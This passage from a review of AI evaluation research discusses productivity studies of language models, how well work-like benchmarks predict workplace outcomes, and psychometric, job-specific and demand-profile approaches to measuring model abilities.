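Other studies have found that newer models do help. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. Hua also cites an earlier study in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot received a better model in 2022.

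Merali measured progress by release date and training computation, so the experiment does not show that any particular benchmark predicts time saved. AI raised participants' earnings by $1.58 per minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 per minute on tasks that needed several steps with other software. Participants used a plain chatbot, so current agents might do better on the multi-step tasks. AI also improved the quality of people's work, but newer models did not improve it further, even though the models' unaided answers kept getting better. Merali suggests that people stop once the result seems good enough.

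Merali's and Hua's results are compatible. Merali timed people on tasks set by a researcher, while Hua counted finished pieces of work that developers had chosen themselves. A developer who finishes sooner may spend the time saved on something other than more merges. Also, a speed-up of 8% a year would amount to perhaps 2% or 3% between models released a few months apart, which is too small for Hua to have detected in weekly merges.

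Tests that resemble work more closely may predict it better. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) built benchmarks from what people ask models to do in 143 kinds of work activity. Scores on these benchmarks predicted how models did in different occupations on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, better than scores on general capability benchmarks did. But GDPval is itself a benchmark that tests models in isolation, so this is evidence that work-like tests agree with each other, and only indirect evidence that they predict results in a workplace.

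### Psychometric tests, narrow tests and demand profiles

Researchers worried about whether language benchmarks measured the right thing long before GPT-3. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and identified 22 recurring concerns, including construct validity. The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much they are meant to preserve the idea of a general ability.

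In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose that evaluators organise tests by underlying ability instead of by task, as the designers of psychological tests do. These designers define an ability and its parts, write items for each part, discard items that give odd results, and check whether the scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts. This would address most of the faults that Bean and colleagues found, but it would take much longer than collecting exam questions, and the results of methods for finding hidden abilities depend on which models are in the sample.

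When someone has to decide whether to deploy a model, Saxon and colleagues would test it against the rules of the intended job rather than for general abilities. This approach has the best ecological validity because people who know the job set the standard. But every use needs its own test, and a good result on an airline's policies is little help to a hospital. A narrow test also depends on the quality of its criteria. SWE-bench Verified tested a well-defined job, but METR's maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed.

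With demand profiles, anyone can rate a new task on the scales without collecting results from many models, then compare the task's demands with a model's abilities. If a task needs level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, the profile predicts failure and gives a reason for it. That makes it more useful than an average score for deciding which jobs to give to a cheaper model. But the 18 scales are one choice among many, largely taken from research on people, and a language model does the rating. For jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, predictions with an AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks are not reliable enough to replace a direct test.

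The approaches can also be combined. Bean and colleagues suggest rating each GSM8K problem for how much reading and how much logic it needs, so that evaluators can tell which of the two causes the errors. Researchers could also test Hua's explanation by rating the demands of the jobs that developers gave to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If nearly all the jobs fell below both models' abilities, the 11-point gap between the models on SWE-Bench Pro should have made no difference to how many jobs were finished. If many of the jobs lay between the two models' abilities, Hua would need another explanation.
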